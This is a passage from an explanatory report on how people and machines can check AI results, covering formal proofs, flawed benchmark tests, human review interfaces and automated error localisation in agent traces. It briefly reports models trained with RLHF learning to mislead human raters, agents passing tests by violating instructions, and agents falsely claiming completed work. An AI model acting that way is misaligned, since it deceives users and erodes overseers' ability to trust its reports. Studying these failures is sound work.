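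To know that a system was right 95% of the time, someone must also have known the correct answers. Computational reliabilism therefore extends trust from tasks whose outcomes can be checked to similar tasks whose outcomes can't, and it helps little where nobody has ever been able to check. AI developers also replace models, prompts and tools within months, so part of any track record describes a system that no longer exists.

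A model's track record is less useful once the user suspects an error. If the model has been right in 95% of sessions but the totals in this one contradict each other, 95% is too optimistic for this session. A good record can justify relying on an answer when nothing seems wrong, but it can't settle whether a suspect answer is right. An outcome check can, because it tests that particular answer.

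### Proofs that a computer can check

Judging the result and ignoring the path works best in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms it uses, however many false starts came before. Someone who published only such proofs would have little need for the preface Makinson describes, in which an author admits that the book probably contains errors. A project description on Reservoir, a public index of Lean packages, calls formal mathematics the one domain where "you don't have to trust the worker". *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, also offers formal proof as a remedy for the unreliability of language models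 in research.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, dated 6 October 2026, announced new results from an unreleased model. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and the average result took the equivalent of three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

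Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes one such error, a wrong sign that came to light within a day. It invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on, and OpenAI withdrew all three. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, they belonged to a cluster without Lean proofs. Lean's kernel is designed to catch false steps of this kind. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes that included repaired proofs and corrected claims.

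These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but its overall error rate is unknown because nobody had checked the rest to the same standard. Thezvi argues that the model's own verification must be good, since many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and have found few. That would be stronger evidence if mathematicians had already read most of the work. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, overwhelming. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that some later corrections were for faults that invalidated a paper's conclusions. It also reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the part of the release that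 has no Lean proofs.

The number of attempts is another reason for caution. If the model failed on 3,600 problems and an informal review wrongly passed 1% of those failures, 36 false results would enter the collection. OpenAI has not published how often its selection makes this mistake, but an earlier and much smaller case shows that it can happen. In February 2026, OpenAI attempted ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. It acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on these problems is hard to establish without expert review. OpenAI first claimed six solutions and then withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

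The unformalised manuscripts also weaken the claim that checking takes less work than producing. In a few hours, a model can write a paper that takes a specialist far longer to judge. Formalisation can make checking the easier task again, though it also takes time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* says OpenAI reported spending about 88 hours developing the solution for its September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and 17 hours formalising and verifying it.

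### What a formal proof leaves open

The kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to check that the statement and the definitions it uses match what the mathematician meant.

The mismatch can be hard to see. In the natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 because the result must also be a natural number, so a theorem about differences may not mean what a reader expects. A statement can also include contradictory assumptions, which make the proof worthless because anything follows from them. Such mistakes are common enough that Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*, a library of open problems written in Lean, invites contributors to report and fix "misformalisations".

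The travel session could have included a valid formal proof that relied on a false price. Lean would accept a proof that, if the lodging costs $317, the lodging and flights together are within the budget. The false price would be an assumption in the theorem's statement, and Lean's kernel cannot check it against a hotel listing.

Formalisation reduces how much a person has to read. In August 2026 OpenAI published a 249-page document containing ten mathematical results, each with a proof that a machine can recheck, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes. A reader who trusts Lean can skip the arguments and study the formal statements. Checking those statements is more important because the same model found the results and formalised them, according to the company's description quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics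 Problems*. An error in how the model interpreted a problem could appear in both the proof and the statement.

A correct proof of the intended theorem may still be of little interest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field, number theory. Infobae reports that he considered only seven notable and found only one with a Lean verification.

### When the test is wrong

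Most work has no equivalent of the Lean kernel. Software developers, for example, rely on tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the output with what the developer expects. A pass shows that the program works in those cases, but it could still fail on inputs that nobody tried, and the developer's expectation may itself be mistaken.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, has 500 real problems from open-source software, with tests that decide whether an agent's repair works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of them, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions, which is about 16% of the benchmark even if all the unaudited problems are sound. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembers a repair may do worse on a new problem, so its benchmark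 score may overstate its reliability.

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) found similar false rejections in tests of agents that use websites. GPT-5.5 attempted 165 tasks, such as finding a sales report or planning a route, in four settings with different step limits and guidance. An automatic scorer marked each run, and people then reviewed those it marked as failures, using the state of the website, screenshots and the agent's final answer. They found 47 successes that the scorer had missed, between 9 and 14 in each setting. Counting these raised the success rate in the best setting from 30.9% to 38.2%.

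The scorer often rejected a correct answer because of its format, or missed a change the agent had made. In one task, the agent worked out a driving time of about three hours and 24 minutes by its fourth step, which would have given a user the answer, but it failed because it used an invalid format to finish.

False rejections waste good work, but false acceptances are worse for someone deciding whether to rely on a result. Gan and colleagues reviewed only failed runs, so their audit cannot show how often the scorer passed a wrong result. There is evidence of false acceptances in coding, where Yu and colleagues (*UTBoost*, 2025) generated additional tests for SWE-bench and found 345 incorrect repairs that the original tests had passed.

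The web audit also shows why an agent's own report can't replace a test, even a flawed one. In seven of the 102 failed runs in the best setting, the agent reported 100% completion. In one failed task, the agent entered the dates for a sales report but never ran it, although its notes recorded substantial progress.

### Comparing with a source, and running it again

For a factual claim, the simplest outcome check is to look at the source. This can confirm that the source exists and supports the claim, but the user still has to understand the source correctly. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A website did list them as open, but its owner, Thomas Bloom, explained that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough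 that never happened* reports. GPT-5 had found solutions that other mathematicians had already published, so the announcement was wrong even if the solutions were correct.

A user with no source to consult can run the task again from the start, which helps catch random mistakes. Good and bad attempts differed widely in Laban and Hayashi's sharded conversations, so a second attempt would often have exposed a bad first one. Reruns can also test claims about the system. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every October manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others replicate the results. A Lean proof can establish a theorem without a rerun, but it can't show how much help the model had.

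Agreement is weaker evidence when the runs share a cause of error. In the travel session, another run that received the same search result could easily have made the same guess about the price.

Suppose a model always gives the same wrong answer to 10% of questions. On the other 90%, it is right nine times out of ten, and its mistakes are random enough never to match. If two runs agree, the probability that they are right is

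(0.9 × 0.9²) / (0.9 × 0.9² + 0.1) ≈ 0.88

If five runs all agree, the probability that their answer is right is lower, at 84%. Random mistakes often break up agreement on the questions the model can answer, but not on the ones it always gets wrong. Taking the most common answer from many runs helps more, but it can never be right on more than 90% of the questions.

Using a different model removes only some of the shared causes of error. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had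 highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The study covered only models from 2025 or earlier, but the trend gives no reason to expect stronger models to make more independent errors.

A rerun is therefore most informative when it uses different evidence as well as a different model. In the travel case, a second agent that called the property would be a better check than five agents reading the same search result.

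### Results that only look right

A user may read an answer, find it convincing and believe they have checked it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how wrong this belief can be. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. The researchers, who already knew which outputs were correct, asked people to judge computer programs and answers to questions about long passages within three to ten minutes.

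After the training, the models convinced people more often but were no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs. Some models had learned to invent or select evidence for a wrong answer. In programming, they wrote faulty code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests people tried. The models were small by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about systems in use in 2026. But the cause is more general, because developers who reward a model for passing a check also reward any way of passing it without doing the task.

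Automatic tests have the same weakness. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered coding tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. An agent could pass only by violating the instructions, and frontier models often did. A user who saw only the passing tests would have accepted work that broke their instructions. A check is better evidence if the agent cannot see or edit it and nobody used it to train the agent.

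Poor writing makes a proof harder to check but doesn't make it false, so judging by appearance can also be unfair to a correct result. According to Infobae, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of OpenAI's October manuscripts as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

### When there is nothing to check against

For some of the work people most want from AI systems, they can't check the outcome when they need to. A forecast of a 70% chance that an event will happen is compatible with either outcome. Users need a large set of forecasts to see whether events rated at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and they have to wait for the results. A good record on next month's elections may be weak evidence of accuracy about technology in 2040.

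Strategic advice is even harder to judge. A company that follows an AI system's advice to enter a market never learns what would have happened if it had stayed out. Luck also affects the result, which may not reflect the quality of the advice. The company can check the figures and quotations in the report before it acts, but the recommendation may depend mostly on an assumption about how competitors will respond.

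Open-ended research can also be only partly checked from its results. A user can rerun an analysis or check a proof, but no test shows that the question was worth asking or that the agent didn't overlook a better explanation. If the agent reports that it found no evidence against its conclusion, the result looks the same whether it searched carefully or hardly at all, so someone has to look at what it did to tell the difference.

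## The case for human review of the record

If no outcome check can settle whether a result is right, someone can still read the trace of the model's reasoning. The argument for having the user do this is that users know things about their own task that no test contains, and that they miss errors in today's traces mainly because the software presents them badly. If both claims hold, a better record would let users find a false premise themselves.

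### What only the user knows

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent operates a web browser. In one task, a family of two adults and two children wants to know how much it would save by buying annual passes for the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. The aquarium's prices vary by day, and there are separate prices for Washington State residents, who have to tick a box to claim them.

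The agent consistently assumed that the family lived outside the state. For the Seattle Children's Museum, whose website shows all its prices on one page, it consistently assumed that the family lived in the state. In both cases it seems to have taken the easiest path through the site. An automatic test with one stored answer would apply the same assumption to every family, but a family that saw the assumption would immediately know whether it was true.

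Users also settle some questions only when they see a result, so nobody can write those choices into a test beforehand. Three participants who noticed that prices changed from day to day each wanted a different calculation, based on the average, highest or weekend price. In the recipe task, one of the three also saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that five was probably good enough.

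Some people also need to understand the work, even if it is correct. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes a developer who reads and approves every line an agent writes for serious projects, because colleagues make decisions that depend on the developer knowing exactly how the code works.

### What people miss in an ordinary trace

The first of the three Magentic-UI studies involved twelve employees of a large technology company who knew about agents but had never used this one. The interface showed them the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. The participants ran three tasks at once and could step in while the agent worked. The result was wrong in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online basket, five of ten attempts to list a recipe site's tuna appetisers, and ten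 of twelve aquarium calculations.

In six of the aquarium sessions, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three found the right answer. The lodging agent made the same kind of error in the travel session. In the failed pizza order, the agent logged that it had added three items. The participant read and believed the log, but the basket contained only two.

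Participants complained that the record was long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the record only if something in the answer seemed wrong. This saves time, but a wrong total that looks plausible gives them no reason to check the record.

A better display would prevent only some of these failures. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

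### Three shorter records

In the second study, twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first, judged finished tasks. They could call the answer right or wrong, or say they had too little information to tell. The researchers had replaced the long trace with three kinds of summary, each linked to annotated screenshots, though the full trace was still available.

The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The Citation design gave a short justification of the answer, with links to the evidence. The Specification listed the requirements an answer had to meet, such as that a train ticket be for a Friday. It also listed the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum member would not bring guests.

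| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

The Specification did best, but each design had its own three tasks, so its tasks may have been easier to judge. Participants also spent over two minutes longer with it and went back to the full trace more often, which may explain part of its advantage. Some participants found it confusing because it separated the facts from the order in which the agent had found them.

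On average, participants liked the full trace least, but the eight who also ranked the displays for checking an answer put it first.

### Why a reasonable process misled people

When participants accepted a wrong answer, their most common reason was that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Participants did worst on wrong answers with the Flowchart, which emphasized the process most.

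A summary of a process shows which steps the agent took, but many of the errors were in how it carried out a step. The summary "Find the ticket prices, multiply by four visits and compare with the annual pass" would be the same whether the youth price was real or invented. The travel session, including its budget check, would also have looked sensible in a summary.

A reasonable process is therefore weak evidence for an answer if wrong answers usually have one too. Suppose that 60% of an agent's answers are right, and that its summary looks reasonable for 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones. After reading a reasonable summary, the user should raise the probability that the answer is right only from 60% to 63%:

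(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.85) ≈ 0.63

A summary with an obvious gap would lower it to 33%. This fits what participants found. One correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never read the reviews to see whether the reviewer had a child. A summary of the process can reveal a missing step much better than it can reveal a step that was done badly.

Supporting evidence could mislead people in a similar way. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because the interface showed evidence for every criterion they could think of, and others believed they had checked thoroughly without opening all the screenshots. One pointed out that a reviewer who follows the agent's citations checks the sources it chose and doesn't see the ones it ignored.

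### The interface that listed requirements and assumptions

For the third study, the researchers built the Specification into the full trace. The new interface marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. It also listed the agent's assumptions. Clicking an entry took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot.

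Twelve new participants each checked eight answers from an agent running GPT-5, four with the new interface and four with a copy of the old one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use the web freely.

The researchers measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. They treated 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

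| Measure | Old display | New interface | Hedges' *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when finding an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when missing an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

People found errors faster with the new interface but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right. With twelve participants, all three estimates are rough. The true time saving could be zero, and there could be a useful gain in accuracy that the study was too small to detect. Only the interval for misplaced confidence excludes zero, and it does so narrowly.

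The published percentages and averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small difference in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that participants rejected when they used the old interface.

With the new interface, participants accepted 35 answers, of which 11 (31%) were wrong, compared with 50% of all the answers they reviewed. All 13 answers they rejected were wrong. In this study, a reviewer's objection was strong evidence of an error, but approval was only modest evidence that the answer was correct.

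Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may have added to the false confidence. The researchers had prepared the ticks by hand to match the trace, even where it was wrong, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent had falsely claimed to meet it. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to judge, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

A working product would have to find the assumptions automatically, which this study did not test. In the travel session, the user would have known exactly what to check if they had seen the entry "the listed price covers both nights". But the lodging agent had treated this as a fact, so another model or a person would have had to recognise it as an assumption.

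### Showing only the evidence

Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, began by measuring how much of a trace a reviewer needs. Two researchers read 96 sessions by web agents, with 1,177 steps in total, and marked the steps someone would need to verify how the agent reached its answer. Only 297 steps, or 25%, qualified. The rest were mostly page loading, failed actions and abandoned searches. The sessions averaged 12 steps, so the share may be different in sessions with hundreds.

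The HANSEL system tries to find the useful part of an agent's log automatically. It first converts the log into a standard sequence of steps, each recording the agent's observation, reasoning, action and web address, and groups consecutive steps on the same page. A language model, GPT-5.4, uses this sequence, the user's request and the final answer to select the pages that the answer relied on and the facts, filters or search terms that mattered on each. Finally, HANSEL opens the selected pages in a live browser, repeats the agent's clicks and searches to restore what the agent saw, and highlights the evidence in red.

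One example is a search for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. The agent applied the student filter and sorted by price correctly, but searched in Highland Park, a different city. An ordinary link might open the apartment site without these settings. HANSEL shows the page with "Highland Park" in the search box, so the user can change it to "Detroit" and get the right list without starting again.

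The researchers compared HANSEL's selection with their own. Its precision was 80.2%, meaning that about four in five of the pages it selected were evidence. Its recall was 86.3%, meaning that it missed about 29 of the 211 evidence pages. The misses matter more to a reviewer than the unnecessary pages, which waste a few seconds each, because a missed page may contain the error. HANSEL also highlighted some text that did not appear on the page, because the language model had mistakenly treated reasoning as page content.

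An empty selection of evidence can also be useful. When one agent was asked to find the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to a museum in Philadelphia, it answered from "domain knowledge" without relying on any page it had visited. HANSEL would have no evidence to show for that answer, which would warn the user that the answer needed checking.

Fourteen people then used HANSEL for four tasks and an ordinary interface with source links for another four. Both interfaces included the step-by-step trace. Half the agent's answers were wrong, and participants had five minutes per task to accept the answer or correct it. When they submitted a correct answer, they took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 with the ordinary interface. They also reported less effort with HANSEL.

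That comparison covers only the 88 trials that ended in a correct answer, so it leaves out any time people saved by approving a wrong answer quickly. The researchers estimated almost the same saving across all 112 trials, 45 seconds compared with 43.

The gain in accuracy was less clear. Participants submitted a correct answer in 82% of trials with HANSEL and 75% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the agent was wrong, they reached the right answer in 19 of 28 trials with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. But their average confidence was 6.1 out of 7 with HANSEL, up from 4.8 without it. Zhang, Hwang and Nam noticed that some people checked only whether the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were correct. Magentic-UI's users made a similar mistake when a process looked reasonable.

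Both studies therefore provide some evidence that a better record saves time and makes people more confident. Neither shows that it helps people catch more errors, though both were too small to rule out a moderate benefit. They may also overstate how well human review works in general, because the participants knew that researchers were watching and that their task was to judge the answer. In ordinary use, people have less reason to check carefully.

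### Agents that wear down their overseers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that better presentation alone cannot solve the problem. A good reviewer needs attention, judgement and knowledge of the subject, and people maintain these partly by doing the work. When an agent does the work instead, the reviewer gets less practice and has more to read. The reviewer is then least prepared for the rare cases in which a person is most needed. The paper's phrase for this, "oversight degrades the overseer", is a version of the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983.

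They add that bad reviewing could make AI systems harder to review. Developers often use human approval to train and evaluate their systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training on their approvals will encourage more output like that, and later errors will be harder to see. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, training on human ratings made models' wrong answers more convincing, which supports part of this argument. It is still unknown whether the whole cycle occurs in deployed agents.

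Interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 show how people review under pressure. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts:

- treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it did
- accepting code because it passed the tests
- skimming the output and the agent's explanations for signs of trouble
- trusting the agent when the subject was unfamiliar.

One developer released a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Another spent a long time working out how to change something as small as a font size, because they had not written the code. Developers also had to review the code again after each correction, since the agent might have changed something else.

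Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations because nobody can read everything an agent produces. Their interviews show that developers take these shortcuts, but don't measure how often errors get through as a result. Twelve of the developers worked at the researchers' own company, and most delegated fairly small tasks. Samir Passi co-wrote both this study and the paper with Mitchell, so the two are not independent sources.

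The evidence that overseers lose their skills is weaker than the evidence that they take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other kinds of automation, on users' own reports, and on early findings such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They do not cite an experiment that tracks overseers of agents for months and tests whether they catch fewer errors over time. The decline they describe is plausible, but its size is unknown.

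Two biases are a problem even for a fresh and skilled reviewer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with an answer if they see it before forming their own. A user who reads the agent's conclusion before its trace is exposed to both.

### Does adding a person help?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people working with an AI system against each working alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

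When people were better than the AI system, combining the two beat either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the system was better, adding a person made its results worse (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, an AI system identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%, and together they reached 69%. On photographs of birds, the system again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI system.

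Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same three researchers published an update for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, and shows a similar pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI system alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers made only small checks, so the exact values deserve some caution.

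In the first analysis, explaining the AI system's answer made no significant difference, but in the second, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The second result is exploratory, and other features of the experiments that used explanations could be responsible for it.

This research seriously challenges the idea that a person at the end always makes a result safer, but it is weaker evidence against review by a user who already suspects an error. In over 95% of the systems in the earlier analysis, a person made the final decision after getting the AI system's input, and the alternative was to accept the system's answer every time. The system's average accuracy, like any track record, overstates the reliability of an answer that already looks wrong. Most of the experiments also involved choosing between a few options, so they provide little evidence about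 reading a record of a hundred steps.

The results do suggest that users can add most by checking the premises about themselves, since they know more than an agent about where they live, what they can spend and which compromises they would accept. They may be worse than software at comparing hundreds of figures. In the 2026 analysis, dividing a task between people and AI was associated with better results, although that finding is exploratory too.

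### Making reviewers think

One way to counter automation bias is cognitive forcing, which means designing the interface so that people have to think before they accept an answer, for example by writing down their own first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the idea on nutrition decisions in which some of the AI system's suggestions were wrong, and found that it can reduce overreliance. However, people may dislike the designs that help them most, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge.

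This experiment involved single suggestions from a system that predates today's agents. HANSEL and the Magentic-UI studies both propose adding cognitive forcing to their interfaces, but neither tests it. It is therefore unknown whether cognitive forcing would help people find errors in a long trace.

Mitchell and her co-authors suggest asking the reviewer "what assumption does this approval rest on?" at important moments. A simpler version might have helped in the travel session. If the user had needed to write down the price of the lodging before approving the itinerary, they would have had to look for it in the trace, because the itinerary didn't list it.

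### Making checks easier

People are more likely to check an answer if checking takes little effort. In experiments with simulated advice about mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can reduce overreliance. But *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews recent experiments with language models and reports that explanations alone can make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when there were cited sources or noticeable inconsistencies.

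The difference may be whether an explanation gives people something they can easily test. A reader can follow a suggested route through a maze and see whether it hits a wall. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a fluent paragraph about why an answer is right may only make the answer feel complete.

General warnings seem to do little. In one experiment in the review, medical students who saw the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" were as influenced by its diagnostic advice as students who saw no warning. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail were more useful and helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. An AI travel agent, for example, could tell users that it sometimes guesses whether a price is per night or for the whole stay. Most of these experiments measured only whether people relied on the answer, so they rarely show whether people became more doubtful,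 checked more or checked better.

HANSEL makes checking easier by letting the reviewer work directly with the evidence. In half of the correctly completed trials, participants finished without leaving HANSEL. With the ordinary interface, they finished without leaving it in only 2 of 42, because they usually had to open web pages and repeat the agent's searches. Skipping those steps explains the time they saved with HANSEL, and that time could matter a good deal to someone who would otherwise not check at all.

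Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools would help, but point out that no interface can give a tired reviewer a rest or teach them an unfamiliar subject. They recommend breaks, regular practice without AI, and reviewers who don't benefit from approving the result. They also recommend planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers find them.

An organisation could estimate how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in the results they review. Suppose 10% of an agent's results are wrong and reviewers perform like the participants who used the new Magentic-UI interface, catching 13 of 24 wrong results and rejecting no correct ones. Of the results they approve, 4.8% will still be wrong. A second reviewer who performs equally well would reduce this to about 2.3% if the two missed errors independently, but two people who both find the process reasonable will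 often miss the same error. The planted errors also need to resemble the agent's own. If they are easier to spot than an invented youth price or a misread lodging total, the organisation will overestimate its reviewers.

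## The case for having another model find the error

Annotators for *LongRCA Bench* usually took 30 to 40 minutes to find the root step of one failed session. At that rate, a company whose agents fail 100 times a day would need about 58 hours of reading every day. The average trace in the benchmark has about 182,000 characters, the length of roughly 30,000 words of English. Another language model can read all of this without tiring, and developers can run it on every session.

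Finding the error is also a well-defined prediction task. The answer is a step number, so researchers can compare methods by checking their answers against the step that people chose. A person can check the model's suggestion, which is usually easier than finding the error without help. For example, a user told to check whether $317 covered both nights would only need to open the listing.

### What the model has to predict

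A trace with *T* steps is a sequence *H* = (*h*₀, ..., *h*ₜ₋₁), where *t* = *T*. Human annotators have recorded the root step *r*\* and the responsible agent *a*\*. The reviewing model receives the trace of a session that failed and returns its own guesses, *r* and *a*. Over *N* sessions, its scores are

exact-step accuracy = (number of sessions in which *r* = *r*\*) / *N*

agent accuracy = (number of sessions in which *a* = *a*\*) / *N*

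Under exact-step accuracy, a guess that is off by one step counts as wrong. The average session in *LongRCA Bench* has 156 steps, and a random guess in a session of that length would be right 0.6% of the time. Agent accuracy is easier because a session has only a few agents. Zhang and colleagues calculated that always blaming the agent most often at fault in each kind of task would score about 40%, so a score of 50% is only about 10 points better than that simple rule.

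### Three simple ways to read a trace

The simplest method is to give the model the whole trace at once and ask which step contains the error. The trace includes all the evidence, but the model has to find a few relevant lines in a very long text.

A second method shows the model one step at a time and stops when the model judges that a step is the decisive error. A false alarm on an earlier step therefore ends the search before it reaches the real error. In the travel session, 73 steps come before the root step. If the model had a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each one, it would reach the root step only 0.98^73 ≈ 23% of the time.

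Binary search is meant to reduce the amount of reading. Software developers use it to find the change that introduced a bug. They test a version from the middle of the project's history, keep the half that must contain the change, and repeat. A thousand versions take about ten tests. This works because the test is reliable and the bug, once introduced, is normally present in every later version.

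An AI session has neither advantage. Nobody can run a test on the first half of a travel plan, so a model has to read it and judge whether the decisive error has already happened. That half may also contain errors that turn out not to matter. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) counted 381 errors in 50 failed sessions, more than seven per session. Agents later repaired 62% of the 331 errors that were not decisive.

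Each verdict halves the number of steps left, so a 156-step session needs about eight verdicts. If each is right 90% of the time and mistakes are independent, the probability that all eight are right is

0.9^8 ≈ 0.43

One wrong verdict discards the half that contains the root step, and the search can't return to it. For the search to succeed 90% of the time, each of the model's verdicts would need to be right 98.7% of the time. Taking the majority of three verdicts at every stage would raise the success rate from 43% to about 80%, but only if the mistakes were independent, and a model that rereads the same text will often make the same mistake.

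On *LongRCA Bench*, binary search found the root step in 3.4% of sessions. That is the rate to expect if every session had 156 steps and each verdict had about a 66% chance of being right. Results also vary widely between collections. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports binary search scores from 0.8% to 59.9% with one small model, Qwen3.5-9B. One possible reason is that a model that keeps choosing the same half always ends up at the same end of the trace, which helps if most of a collection's errors are there.

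### Tracing an error back to its source

The most obvious problem in a trace is often a consequence of the root error. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a customer wanted to change an airline booking and spend no more than $200. Upgrading both flights to business class would have cost $408, so the customer asked about upgrading only one. The airline required every flight in a booking to have the same class, but at step 25 the agent offered to upgrade one flight for $152. It then made an invalid change to the booking, the payment failed, and it tried one payment method after another before transferring the customer to a human. A reviewer looking for the most visible problem would probably choose a failed payment instead of the offer at step 25.

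The earliest mistake, at step 13, would also be the wrong choice. The agent left a $30 insurance fee out of its calculation, but correcting this would not have made the upgrade possible.

TRAJDEBUG handles such cases by tracking what happens to each error. A language model looks for places where the agent's words or actions conflict with something else, such as the user's request or an earlier result, and it must quote both sides. It then groups conflicts that concern the same thing and checks whether the agent resolved them. In the airline session, it found 15 conflicts, grouped them into nine errors and discarded five that the agent had resolved. From the remaining four, it correctly chose step 25.

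Quoting both sides prevents vague accusations, but it could also exclude a real error. In the travel session, the search result did not show whether prices were per night, so the trace may have contained nothing to quote against the lodging agent's "2 nights".

*FALAT*, by Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), makes more use of how steps depend on one another. It works in stages:

1. A language model describes how the agents should approach the task and what could go wrong. It sees the request, the agents' roles and tools, and the failed answer, but none of the steps in between, so the agents' mistaken reasoning cannot influence its expectations.
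2. It summarises the trace at different levels of detail and marks steps that depart from those expectations or are internally inconsistent.
3. It labels how pairs of suspect steps are related. A later step may build on an earlier one, repeat it, correct it, ignore it or introduce a new error. If a step merely builds on a corrupted result, the search moves back to where that result came from. If nothing later used a step's output, the step is normally dropped.
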